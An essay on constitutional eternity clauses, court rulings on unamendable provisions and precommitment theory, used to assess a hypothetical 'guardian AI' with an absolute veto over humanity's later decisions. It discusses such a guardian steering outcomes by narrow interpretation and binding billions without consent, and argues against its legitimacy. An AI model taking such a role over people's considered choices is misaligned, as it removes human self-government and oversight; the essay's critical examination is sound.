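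The dissenters had a strong logical point. If judges read the eternity clause's limits into every amendment, hardly any amendment can breach the clause unless it expressly excludes those limits. Still, the clause limited what the amendment could do while leaving its text intact, and the people who brought the case won real protection because the Court made Parliament rewrite the surveillance law.

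A guardian AI that followed the majority's method would rarely need its veto. It could interpret a decision narrowly, let it through, and then control how people carried it out. The guardian would block fewer of humanity's votes outright, but its power would be closer to steering, which Yudkowsky forbade, than to the off switch he allowed.

### The Lisbon judgment

The Federal Constitutional Court gave its fullest account of the clause's purpose in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the European Union. Several members of the Bundestag and other citizens had complained that the treaty would take so much power from the Bundestag that elections to it would lose their meaning. The judges found the treaty compatible with the Basic Law, but forbade Germany to complete ratification until Parliament had given itself a stronger say in later changes to the EU's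 powers. They were unanimous on the outcome but split seven to one on the reasons.

The judges also upheld an amendment made for the treaty. It let a quarter of the Bundestag's members require the chamber to bring a case before the EU's Court of Justice if they thought an EU law dealt with something best left to member states. This departed from majority rule, but the judges did not object because the minority could only start a lawsuit and could not decide anything.

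The judges explained the clause as a limit on the people's representatives. The people used their constituent power to adopt the Basic Law and never gave Parliament or any other state body a mandate to change the Basic Law's identity. A body that did so would therefore encroach on the people's power. On this view, a court that strikes down a forbidden amendment defends the people against politicians who exceed their authority.

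This justification does not fit a guardian very well. In Cases A and B, the people themselves vote after a century of deliberation, so the guardian cannot claim to protect them from disobedient representatives. It would have to show that a people can lack authority over its own future, which the Court did not need to show to restrain the Bundestag.

### Has the Court ever annulled an amendment?

The Federal Constitutional Court has never annulled an amendment under the eternity clause. It upheld the Lisbon amendment, citing earlier reviews from 1970, 1996 and 2004 where it had also upheld the amendments.

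This record has several possible explanations. Politicians and ministry lawyers know about the clause and may drop or soften proposals that would breach it, but such decisions leave little public trace. Amendments need two-thirds majorities in both chambers, which usually requires support from rival parties and makes extreme amendments unlikely. The Court also reads the clause narrowly and can uphold a doubtful amendment by interpreting it in a way that complies with the clause.

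A court can therefore influence politics for decades without using its strongest power. But Germany provides no example of a court blocking a constitutional change that a determined majority still wanted, or of a government obeying such a ruling. Courts in some other countries have struck amendments down.

### How eternal is the clause?

Under Article 146, the last article of the Basic Law, the Basic Law ceases to apply on the day when a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. The original version was meant for reunification. But in October 1990 the East German Länder joined the existing Federal Republic, and Germans did not write a new constitution. Parliament kept Article 146 in a revised form. The article sets no procedure for adopting a new constitution and does not specify whether a referendum is required.

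German constitutional lawyers disagree about whether the eternity clause would bind a new constitution. Those who say it would not can point to its wording, which forbids certain amendments to the Basic Law but does not mention replacing it. Opponents answer that Article 146, through which a new constitution can be adopted, was itself rewritten by Parliament in 1990 under its amending power. A limited power cannot create an unlimited one, they say, so the new constitution must still respect the clause. Another argument for limits is that human dignity is universal and binds every people, whatever its constitution says.

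In the Lisbon judgment, the Court said that Article 146 confirms a right to make a constitution, and that this right existed before the Basic Law. It also said that only voters, not any state body, could decide to turn Germany into a member state of a European federation. But it expressly left open whether the universal character of dignity, freedom and equality would limit even the people if they adopted a new constitution in legal continuity with the Basic Law.

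If constituent power has no limits, a people adopting a new constitution may go ahead with the decision in either invented case, A or B. If the clause also binds the people, it blocks any decision that judges consider contrary to dignity, which could include the one in Case B. An appeal to universal dignity could distinguish the two cases only if the judges understood dignity better than the people who made the rule in Case B.

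Enforcing the clause against a new constitution would be awkward in any case. Judges who declared the new constitution void would be relying on authority from the old one, and a population that had just replaced the old one might ignore them.

### Ross's puzzle

Parliament might also try to remove the clause without replacing the constitution. The underlying problem is whether the rule for amending a constitution can be used to change itself, which the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross examined in a 1969 paper, "On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law". His example was section 88 of the Danish constitution, which requires parliament to pass an amendment, hold an election, pass the same amendment again and then put it to a referendum.

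In simplified form, the puzzle runs as follows:

1. The constitution can change by procedure P, and in no other way.
2. People follow procedure P and adopt a new rule, under which the constitution can change by procedure Q, and in no other way.
3. The constitution can therefore change only by procedure Q.

The conclusion contradicts the first statement, even though the new rule gets its validity from that statement. Ross thought that a valid argument's conclusion could not contradict its own premise, and he doubted that a rule could meaningfully refer to itself. Yet lawyers treat such changes as valid. He explained this by supposing an unwritten rule behind the written ones, under which people must obey the authority set up by section 88 until it names a successor, and then obey the successor.

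The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already answered an earlier version of the puzzle. He argued that there is no contradiction if the rules apply at different times, with procedure P applying until people change it and procedure Q applying afterwards. This seems the simpler solution. Nobody finds it paradoxical when a club that can change its rules by a two-thirds vote uses such a vote to require three-quarters in future.

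But if amending rules can change themselves, a protected principle may be changed in two steps, as New Zealand's voting rules can be. Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects. Read literally, the text seems to allow a two-thirds majority to repeal the clause first and then amend Article 1.

Most German constitutional lawyers say the clause itself cannot be removed. They argue that it implicitly protects itself, because a limit is pointless if the people it restrains can remove it. In 2009 the Court called the clause an "insurmountable limit", which supports this view, but it has never had to rule on an attempt to remove it. A literal reader can reply that the drafters could easily have included the clause in its own list of protected provisions.

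An express ban on repealing the clause would remove the doubt about whether it can be repealed, but someone would still have to enforce the ban. The protection depends on judges recognizing that repealing the clause and then passing an amendment it forbade has the same effect as passing that amendment directly. The makers of a guardian AI would have to decide whether it should read its own rule in the same way. A guardian that read the rule literally might let people vote away its veto and then do what it would have vetoed.

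### Portugal in 1989

Portugal has changed an unamendable list in practice. Its 1976 constitution followed the 1974 revolution that ended a long dictatorship, and Article 290 named more than a dozen matters that every later revision had to respect. Some, such as universal suffrage and the separation of church and state, would be familiar in most democracies. Others reflected the revolution's socialism, including collective ownership of the main means of production and democratic planning of the economy. A separate article declared all nationalisations since April 1974 irreversible.

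By the late 1980s Portugal had joined the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, and its two largest parties agreed on a more open economy. In 1989 they used their combined two-thirds majority to revise the constitution. On the protected list, they replaced collective ownership with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership, and changed the item on planning to fit a mixed economy. They also removed the ban on reversing nationalisations, which allowed privatisation. Parliament thus changed the protected list and lifted the ban in a single law, and no court annulled it.

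Portuguese constitutional lawyers call the two-step method "double revision" and disagree about whether it is legitimate. Its result in 1989 is easy to defend, because an assembly had tried to make one economic system permanent just after a revolution, and people with thirteen more years of experience had reason to want another. This is a mild version of Case B, and double revision worked as a correction channel.

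The two-thirds majority that took collective ownership off Portugal's unamendable list could have taken universal suffrage off in the same way. Universal suffrage stayed because the parties did not want to remove it. After 1989, the list looked more like ordinary entrenchment.

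## What has happened when courts enforced limits on constitutional change?

Newer constitutions are more likely to contain unamendable provisions. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions from 1789 to 2015 and found such provisions in 212, or about 29%. The share was 17% among constitutions adopted before 1945 (52 of 306), 27% among those from 1945 to 1988 (78 of 286), and 55% among those from 1989 to 2015 (82 of 150). The provisions have also become longer and more complex.

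Many of these constitutions have since lapsed, along with their unamendable provisions. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate that constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years. *Eternity Clause* (Witkowski and Serowaniec, 2021) reports that 59 of 193 written constitutions in force contain an eternity clause. An untested clause may be working well or may be useless, so disputes in which somebody asked a court to stop an amendment provide better evidence.

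### Counting the rulings in Europe

In *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, the political scientist Michael Hein analysed 114 decisions by the supreme and constitutional courts of European countries between 1945 and 2016 to find out whether entrenchment clauses had restrained amendments in practice and whether they had worked as their framers intended. Besides eternity clauses, his category includes provisions that only make some parts of a constitution harder to amend than the rest.

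In 28 of the 114 decisions, a court used such a clause to invalidate an amendment. Most of these rulings came from Central and Eastern Europe, including Turkey, after 1990. Hein judged that only about a third of these rulings protected essentials such as democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and that the majority illegitimately restricted democratic self-rule. On these figures, courts across the continent made a useful intervention roughly nine times in seven decades and a harmful one about twice as often. Hein concludes that the clauses are not an effective defence of democracy.

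A 2003 ruling in Bulgaria shows how court intervention can do harm. Under Bulgaria's constitution, only a specially elected Grand National Assembly can change the form of government. When politicians planned to reform the judiciary, the Constitutional Court interpreted "form of government" so broadly that it covered much of the court system, so the ordinary parliament could not pass large parts of the reform. Critics accused the judges of protecting a politicised and allegedly corrupt judicial elite.

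Other rulings are harder to classify. In 2008, Turkey's parliament voted by 411 to 103 to amend the constitution to let women wear headscarves at universities. The Constitutional Court annulled the amendment by 9 to 2 for breaching the unamendable principle of secularism, although the constitution allowed the judges to review only the form of amendments. Whether this defended the republic or attacked religious freedom could depend on whether you asked a secularist or a devout student. Any count like Hein's therefore depends partly on the researcher's view of which amendments were dangerous.

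Hein's companion paper, *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments*, uses a different sample of 153 decisions. There too, courts usually let amendments stand, but most of the rulings that struck them down were harmful to democracy by his standards. The main explanations for this pattern were how democratic the country was, how politicised judicial appointments were, and how fragmented the party system was. He also found that entrenchment clauses encouraged judicial activism, since in most cases they made it possible for claimants to challenge an amendment and for judges to review it.

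### India's judges create a limit

India's 1950 constitution has no eternity clause. Parliament can amend most of it with the support of two-thirds of those voting in each house, if they are also a majority of all its members. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land reforms that limited what the monastery could own. By then, Parliament had amended the constitution to confirm that it could change any provision, including the fundamental rights.

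In Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala, decided on 24 April 1973, India's Supreme Court held by 7 to 6 that Parliament may amend every provision of the constitution but may not destroy its essential features. This became known as the basic structure doctrine. Like Carl Schmitt in 1928, the majority distinguished amending a constitution from destroying it, because a constitution survives being amended.

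Part of the idea came from Germany. In a 1965 lecture in Varanasi, the German legal scholar Dieter Conrad asked whether India's Parliament could use an amendment to bring back the rule of a Mughal emperor. Justice H. R. Khanna, whose vote decided the 1973 case, quoted Conrad in his opinion.

The judges did not agree on what the basic structure contained. Chief Justice Sikri listed the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism, but other judges in the majority gave different lists. The thirteen judges wrote eleven opinions, and four refused to sign a short summary of the Court's decision. Later judges have had to settle the doctrine's content case by case.

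Indira Gandhi's government won most of what it wanted in the case, including the power to amend fundamental rights, but it punished the judges anyway. It made A. N. Ray, one of the dissenters, chief justice, passing over the three most senior remaining judges, who had all voted with the majority and who then resigned.

The doctrine faced a hard test two years later. In June 1975, a court in Allahabad found Gandhi guilty of breaking election law and annulled her election to Parliament. Her government declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Parliament then passed an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election and declared hers valid. In November 1975, five Supreme Court judges heard a challenge to the amendment. Four of them had dissented in 1973, yet the Court applied the new doctrine and struck down the part that protected her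 election. Gandhi still kept her seat, because Parliament had also changed the election law retroactively and the judges accepted that change.

In 1976, Parliament tried to end the doctrine with an amendment stating that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), arguing that a limited power cannot create an unlimited one. Some German lawyers make the same argument about Article 146.

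These rulings are the best evidence that a permanent limit can protect elections, but the Court did not end the Emergency. In April 1976, it held by 4 to 1 that people the government had detained could not ask a court to release them. Voters ended Gandhi's rule in March 1977, after she called an election she expected to win. A new Parliament had undone many of the Emergency amendments before the Court decided *Minerva Mills*.

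Courts elsewhere have borrowed the doctrine, though not always successfully. In 2021, two Kenyan courts used it against the Building Bridges Initiative, a large package of constitutional changes that the president had promoted. Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in 2022 but still stopped the package, because the president had used a procedure that the constitution reserved for ordinary citizens. That ruling did not depend on any permanent limit on what an amendment may contain.

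### Judges rule on their own powers

The basic structure doctrine has also protected Indian judges' control over who becomes a judge. The constitution lets the president appoint senior judges after consulting the chief justice. In 1993, the Supreme Court interpreted "consultation" to mean that the chief justice and the most senior judges, a group called the collegium, had the final say. In 2014, Parliament passed an amendment to replace the collegium with a commission of six: three judges, the law minister and two eminent outsiders. Nobody in either house voted against it, and more than half the states ratified it.

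The Court struck the amendment down by 4 to 1 in October 2015, holding that judicial independence was part of the basic structure and that the commission would damage it. The judges had serious reasons, since the government is the country's biggest litigant and Gandhi had shown in 1973 how it might use appointments. But many democracies with independent courts give politicians a larger role in choosing judges than the amendment would have. Even Justice Kurian Joseph, who voted with the majority, wrote that the collegium lacked transparency. The Court used a doctrine it had invented to decide a dispute about its own power, and its decision restored an appointment system it had also created.

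Israel's Supreme Court faced a similar conflict of interest. Israel has no single written constitution. Its parliament, the Knesset, passes Basic Laws that courts treat as constitutional, and it can change most of them by a simple majority. In July 2023, the governing coalition amended one of them to stop courts from overturning decisions by the government and its ministers for being unreasonable. The vote was 64 to 0 because the opposition boycotted it. All 15 judges heard the challenge, and on 1 January 2024 they struck the amendment down by 8 to 7. It was the first time the Court had annulled a Basic Law, the news agency JNS reported in *In first, Israeli Supreme Court strikes down Basic Law*.

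Israel's Supreme Court made the ruling without an eternity clause to authorise it. Esther Hayut, who had recently retired as the Court's president, reasoned that the Knesset could not pass a Basic Law that denied or directly contradicted Israel's identity as a Jewish and democratic state. Twelve of the 15 judges agreed that the Court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, but only eight thought this amendment was one. David Mintz, one of the dissenters, called the doctrine behind the ruling "amorphous" and warned that it would seriously harm democracy.

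Supporters of the ruling could say that the judges were protecting citizens rather than themselves. A coalition with a bare majority controls both the Knesset and the government, and the country has no second chamber or federal states to restrain it. A year earlier, the Court had used the reasonableness test against the appointment of a minister convicted of tax offences. Still, the ruling struck down an amendment that limited the judges' own power.

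The result also depended on when the Court ruled. Hayut and another member of the majority had retired in October, and Israeli law let them take part in rulings for only three months after retiring. If the Court had waited until late January, the remaining judges would have upheld the amendment by 7 to 6. The government criticised the ruling, which came during the war in Gaza, but did not defy it. In March 2025, the Knesset gave politicians more influence over the committee that selects judges, starting after the next election.

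The courts in India and Israel could both point to a plausible danger, so neither case proves that the judges acted from self-interest. But when a limit is vague, outsiders have no good way to tell. If a court makes a mistake about the length of a presidential term, anyone can check the ruling against the text, but a court enforcing "basic structure" or national "identity" decides both what the rule means and whether someone has broken it.

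### Honduras sets aside its own clause

Honduran judges set aside a ban on presidential re-election even though it was precisely worded. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term, and Article 374 made that limit unamendable. Under Article 239, any official who proposed changing the ban lost their office. The ban addressed a fear, common in Latin America, that a sitting president would use the state's money and police to stay in power, and Honduras had only just left military rule.

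Honduras's unamendable ban on presidential re-election played a part in a coup in 2009. President Manuel Zelaya had planned to poll voters about calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents accused him of seeking re-election, and soldiers flew him out of the country.

Six years later, supporters of another president, Juan Orlando Hernández, achieved what Zelaya's opponents had feared, and did so without an amendment or an assembly. A former president and a group of legislators from Hernández's party asked the Supreme Court to set the ban aside. In April 2015, the five judges of its Constitutional Chamber did so unanimously, though one soon tried to withdraw his vote. They held that the ban violated human rights such as freedom of expression and political participation. They relied on international human rights law and other parts of the constitution to disable a part that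 the constitution had declared permanent.

The part of the ruling about expression had some merit, since Article 239 did punish people for making a proposal, but the judges could have removed that punishment and kept the term limit. In a 2021 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the region's human rights convention contains no right to unlimited re-election.

The judges' appointments help explain the ruling. In December 2012, Congress, then led by Hernández, dismissed four of the chamber's five judges after they ruled against a law on purging the police, and chose their replacements. Hernández ran again in November 2017 and narrowly won the official count, but the secretary general of the Organization of American States called for a new election because of irregularities.

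Portugal's parliament had to change its unamendable list openly, by a two-thirds vote, whereas the Honduran judges needed only an interpretation. Whoever has the final say on what a permanent rule means can therefore end it, even when no one else can.

### Bangladesh and a ruling party's permanent clause

In June 2011, Bangladesh's ruling party, the Awami League of Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, passed the 15th Amendment by 291 to 1, while the main opposition party boycotted the vote. The amendment added Article 7B, the clause at issue, which made the constitution's preamble, opening parts, most of its fundamental rights and its "basic structures" unamendable. Article 7A made attempts to subvert the constitution a serious crime.

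The protected provisions included democracy and the rule of law, but also a new requirement that government offices display the portrait of Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, who led the independence movement and was Hasina's father. An ordinary amendment had turned one party's account of the nation's history into a rule that no later parliament could lawfully change.

The same amendment abolished the caretaker government, a neutral administration that had run the country during elections since 1996. The Appellate Division, the Supreme Court's highest bench, had helped make this possible a month earlier when it ruled 4 to 3 that the caretaker system was undemocratic because the people running it were unelected, although it suggested that the next two elections could still use it. Hasina's party won the next three elections, in 2014, 2018 and 2024, which the opposition either boycotted or called rigged.

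A student-led uprising forced Hasina out in August 2024, and protesters then forced the chief justice and several other senior judges to resign. In December 2024, the High Court struck down Articles 7A and 7B, along with the abolition of the caretaker system and of constitutional referendums. On 9 July 2026, a five-member bench of the Appellate Division upheld that judgment on appeal, the newspaper Bangla Mirror reported. The courts left many other parts of the amendment for Parliament to decide, including the articles on state principles.

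In 2011, judges found the caretaker system incompatible with democracy, and by 2024 they had found the same of its abolition. Three discredited elections held without a caretaker in the intervening years could justify the change. But the judges and the people in power had also changed, so it would be difficult to show from the rulings alone how much of the reversal came from learning and how much from politics.

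The Bangladeshi courts struck down a written eternity clause, and India's Supreme Court had already enforced an unwritten limit on amendment. The key issue in both countries is who holds the amending power. A parliament with only limited power to amend has no obvious authority to take that power away from its successors. This gives judges a reason to distrust permanent clauses that politicians add later, but not clauses in the original constitution.

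Turkey adopted its 1982 constitution, including the unamendable clauses, under military rule, and the clauses have favoured some parties over others. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) cites a count of 27 party bans in Turkey between 1961 and 2019. Courts banned Kurdish parties as threats to the country's unity and Islamist parties as threats to secularism, and the constitution now makes both principles unamendable. Some of these parties had many seats in parliament or belonged to a governing coalition. The chapter argues that misuse is most likely in fragile democracies, which are also the most likely to adopt such clauses.

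### Hungary after 2010

Hungary had no eternity clause when its government set out to replace the constitutional order. The democratic constitution of 1989 required a two-thirds majority in parliament for amendments and for many important laws. Its drafters expected that governments would need opposition votes to reach two-thirds. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 53% of the vote, and the electoral system gave them more than two-thirds of the seats.

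A dispute over a tax showed what such a majority could do to a court. Halmai (2019), in *Transitional Constitutional Unamendability?*, describes how it unfolded:

1. In July 2010, parliament put a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments to state employees. The government said it was aiming at political favourites of its predecessor, but the tax also hit teachers and doctors.
2. In October, the Constitutional Court struck the tax down unanimously.
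3. On the same day, the government introduced amendments to allow some retroactive laws and to stop the Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. Parliament also passed the tax again and extended it to the previous five years.
4. In May 2011, the judges struck down the tax a second time, using the right to human dignity, one of the few grounds the amendments had left them.
5. In July 2011, they refused to review the content of the amendments that had cut their powers.

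By then, Hungary's parliament had adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, without opposition votes. Since 1995, the old constitution had required four-fifths of members to approve the rules for drafting a new one, but a two-thirds majority could repeal that requirement by ordinary amendment. Fidesz had such a majority and repealed it in 2010. Similarly, a simple majority could remove New Zealand's protections for its voting rules.

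The government also changed who enforced the law. It let its own majority control nominations to the Constitutional Court and raised the number of judges on it from 11 to 15. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced about 274 of them out of the ordinary courts. In March 2013, the Fourth Amendment annulled the Constitutional Court's decisions from before 2012, restored several measures that the Court had rejected, and barred it from reviewing the content of amendments. In May, a majority of the Court's judges accepted that they had no authority to review that content.

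Halmai had once hoped that unamendable provisions could prevent abuses of majority rule. After seeing what happened in Hungary, he concluded that such provisions would not have stopped the government, which could have written a new constitution anyway. He argues that they work only where politicians accept constitutional rules, including a court's authority over amendments, as they have in Germany. He points to Poland, where after 2015 a government without enough votes to amend the constitution passed laws that violated it, and a packed constitutional court let them stand. Unamendable provisions limit amendments, so they offer little protection against a government that can achieve its aims without amending the constitution.

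His conclusion about Hungary is counterfactual. An eternity clause would have given the Court a firm ground for reviewing the amendments in July 2011, before Fidesz had appointed most of the judges. Some Hungarian and foreign lawyers hoped that the Court would create such a ground itself, if only to delay the changes or signal that they were illegitimate. But the government had responded to the tax ruling within a day, and it had the votes to respond to another ruling.

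Laws that only a two-thirds majority in parliament could change had protected the settlement of 1989, and they later protected Fidesz's choices. Parliament used them to set rules on the courts, the media, elections and other subjects. Halmai notes that the system stayed in place even between 2015 and 2018, when Fidesz lacked two-thirds of the seats, because its opponents were much further from that threshold.

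### Amendments that nobody proposed

Defenders of unamendable clauses can object that court cases leave out the proposals politicians drop because of a clause. Such decisions may be one reason Germany's Constitutional Court has never annulled an amendment. Witkowski and Serowaniec observe that politicians, as well as judges, invoke these clauses during the drafting of constitutional changes.

Suppose politicians want to pass 100 amendments that would damage democracy, but abandon 90 of them because of an eternity clause. The other ten reach the constitutional court, which strikes down five and wrongly upholds five. The clause and the court have together stopped 95 amendments, but a researcher who studied only the rulings would see just five of those, and a court that failed half the time.

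If the clause also deters politicians from proposing reforms that would have helped people, those losses don't appear in the rulings either. In Case B, an eternity clause might prevent the new practice because nobody bothers to propose something the law forbids. Deterrence increases the number of changes a clause prevents, but it doesn't make those changes more likely to be harmful ones.

Comparing countries that have eternity clauses with countries that do not is an unreliable way to measure deterrence, because countries do not adopt these clauses at random. Germany wrote one after a dictatorship and an occupation, and its later stability also owes something to prosperity, a stable party system and membership of the European Union. Hungary and Poland remained functioning constitutional democracies for more than twenty years after communism without an eternity clause, which Halmai attributes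 to a consensus among politicians on basic principles. Where such a consensus exists, researchers may credit a clause with restraint that politicians would have shown anyway.

### Applying the record to a guardian

The Honduran and Hungarian cases are weaker evidence against a guardian AI than against courts. Politicians there changed the judges or the judges' powers, and nobody could do this to a guardian that was secure against interference. But the decisive act in Honduras was choosing the replacement judges in 2012, and anyone who could shape a guardian's training before it took power would have a similar opportunity, with longer-lasting results.

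No government had captured India's Supreme Court when it ruled on judicial appointments in 2015, and its judges had read the amendment carefully. They still stretched a vague limit to cover a question on which reasonable people disagree. Protecting an AI guardian from interference would not prevent this kind of mistake if its makers had given it a phrase as open as "basic structure", because the error would come from its own reading.

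Courts also had reasons for caution that a guardian would lack. They have no army, so they depend on officials to obey them, and judges know that an angry majority can cut their powers. In 1973, Indian judges let the government amend fundamental rights, but in the same judgment they claimed the power to block later amendments. The restraint Hein found may come partly from respect for democracy and partly from fear of retaliation, and his counts cannot separate the two. Every court in this record was exposed to retaliation, so the record is not evidence of how an enforcer would behave without that fear.

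Whether a ruling is obeyed is a second test of it. Israel's government accepted a decision it hated, and Indian governments have lived with the basic structure doctrine for half a century. A ruling that most people found outrageous might be defied, so judges have a reason to avoid making one. People could not apply this test to a guardian that enforced its own decisions, so Hein's finding that about a third of the invalidations were protective is not an estimate of how often a guardian's vetoes would be right.

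It took an uprising and a change of judges for Bangladesh's High Court to strike down Article 7B, thirteen years after its adoption. A guardian AI enforcing Article 7B would not have faced that pressure, and would still be blocking amendments to the requirement to display Mujib's portrait.

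## Can people bind their later selves, and would that authorise a guardian?

In Bangladesh, one party imposed a permanent clause on everybody else. A permanent limit is easier to defend when the people bound by it chose it. People precommit when they restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. If humanity could precommit to a guardian AI, the guardian's refusals would carry out humanity's own earlier instructions.

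### Ulysses at the mast

The usual model of precommitment comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it anyway, so he plugs his rowers' ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast and keep him there, however much he begs. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster made the story central to the study of self-control in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) gives a much more ordinary example, a smoker who agrees to pay her partner a small fee for every cigarette.

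The political use of the story is older. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who described a state's fundamental laws as the king's permanent decrees. He argued that ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are still obeying the king, just as Ulysses' crew obeyed him by ignoring his pleas. Spinoza gives the example of the Persian kings, who could not repeal established laws, and cites chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. The example is awkward, because in that chapter officials trick King Darius into signing a decree that he cannot revoke. He regrets it while sane and spends the day trying to save Daniel, but has to throw him to the lions.

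The philosopher János Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* why Ulysses remains free when he has himself tied to the mast. Ulysses is clear-headed when he gives the order and knows that he won't be when he begs to be released. He gives the order to restrain himself, and his crew have nothing to decide because he has told them exactly when to untie him. The ropes therefore help him live by his own plans without putting anyone else in charge of his life.

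In *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture on self-binding in politics, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him up or the one who begs for release. They have good evidence for trusting the first. Circe, who knows the Sirens, has described the danger, Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the song, and the spell ends once the ship has passed the island. Spinoza adds that Ulysses thanked the crew afterwards. A guardian's makers could also predict that people would one day demand what the rule forbids, but they would expect such demands whether people had lost their judgment or learned something new. With an absolute veto, there is also no later point, like passing the island, when people could act on their considered view of whether the guardian had been right.

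### When later people simply disagree

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is the best-known critic of the comparison, which he disputes in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). As Kis explains the argument, Ulysses is one man who temporarily loses his judgement, while a people consists of many individuals who disagree in good faith even when they are calm. If a later parliament votes against what a constitutional assembly decided, the distribution of opinion has changed. That is no reason to treat the earlier majority as the people's true self and the later one as mad, though Yudkowsky's imagined Americans of 1800 might well have seen the Americans of 2000 that way.

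Societies sometimes panic, but Waldron answers that panics pass, so a legislature can guard against them with a delay and then let the majority decide. On this reasoning, the story of Ulysses supports at most a suspensive veto, and a century of deliberation would already have given people ample time to calm down.

A defender of the guardian could reply that a whole society might fall for a lasting delusion. The guardian would then need some sign of delusion other than people's rejection of its makers' rule. Kis argues that people who disagree about which decisions are right may still agree on which procedures are likely to produce right ones. He discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters choose independently between two options and that each is slightly more likely than not to choose correctly. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right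 about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. If each is right only 49% of the time, those figures fall to about 26% and 2%.

Large electorates can therefore be very reliable or very unreliable. Kis points out that one vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, and their ignorance may push them all in the same direction. A guardian could look for signs of this in how people deliberated, such as censorship, deception or the exclusion of some groups from the debate. This inquiry would not depend on whether the guardian's makers would have liked the result. But neither invented case includes such a defect, so a guardian that examined only the procedure would have to allow both decisions.

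Waldron also objects that Ulysses' crew needed almost no judgment to keep him tied up until the ship had passed the island, whereas judges must work out what an abstract principle means before applying it. Kis replies that elected representatives use their own judgment too, and that Waldron still regards representative democracy as self-government. Kis thinks people can authorise officials to judge for them, provided that citizens ultimately rule the officials. A guardian with an absolute veto would not meet this condition, so Kis's defence of constitutional precommitment does not extend to it.

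### Who bound whom?

Elster eventually gave up much of his own comparison. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his 2000 book, he credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind. Seip had said, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He pointed out that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

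If a laboratory built a guardian and switched it on, a few thousand people would have bound billions. However wise their rule, this would not be precommitment, because the billions would not have chosen to be bound. Ulysses ordered his own crew to tie him up before they reached the Sirens. The laboratory would be more like the crew of a passing ship who boarded his ship and tied him up without his orders, even if this saved his life and he was grateful.

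A worldwide vote would help to authorise a guardian. If 80% of living adults approved it after an open debate, its makers would have permission from most of the people they were about to bind, although the other 20% would be under a rule they had opposed. But if, a century later, 80% voted for something the guardian forbids, its defenders would have to explain why the earlier majority should win.

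González-Ricoy summarises the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's explanation for constitutions. At rare moments, citizens are deeply interested in constitutional questions, argue about them at length and reach broad agreement. The rest of the time, they take little notice while legislators bargain. Ackerman thinks decisions from the rare moments may properly restrain ordinary politics. With a guardian, however, the later vote in Case A or Case B meets his criteria better, because it follows a century of deliberation that would not have happened when people voted to build the guardian.

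Voting for an arrangement also doesn't always make it democratic. Waldron wrote that if a people voted to try dictatorship, democratic principles might give us a reason to let them, but "it would not follow that dictatorship is democratic". González-Ricoy, who quotes the passage, agrees with him about political rights, which determine how people govern themselves. But he thinks other rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are democratic mainly because people adopted them democratically. On his view, a worldwide vote could give democratic standing to a ban on torture in the guardian's rule, but not to an absolute veto, because who has the final say is part of how people govern themselves.

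In her doctoral dissertation, *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) argues that both defenders and critics of constitutional precommitment wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If she is right, Seip's remark loses much of its force, since later generations could have real commitments that they never made. They would still need a reason to keep a commitment that they had examined and rejected.

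### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson denied that even a unanimous generation could bind the next. His letter of 6 September 1789, published as *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning it or running it down. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend several generations' income in one lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thought that a generation had no more rights than its members, so it could not pass on such debts either.

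He then asked how long a generation's decisions could last. If everyone reached the age of 21 on the same day and died together 34 years later, they could borrow for 34 years at the start, for 33 years one year later, and for only one year at the age of 54. But real generations overlap, so he looked for the date by which most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead:

1. He took a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died.
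2. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. Its population stays at 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21.
3. He worked out how long it would take for half of the adults alive at any one moment, about 174,000 people, to die. The answer was 18 years and 8 months.
4. He rounded this up to 19 years.

Jefferson concluded that a nation could not validly take on debts for longer than 19 years, and that every constitution and law expires after the same period. He called enforcing one for longer "an act of force, and not of right". He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because unequal representation, factions and bribery made repeal difficult. People under a guardian's absolute veto would lack even that imperfect remedy. Five of Jefferson's 19-year periods would have passed by the time of the votes in Cases A and B.

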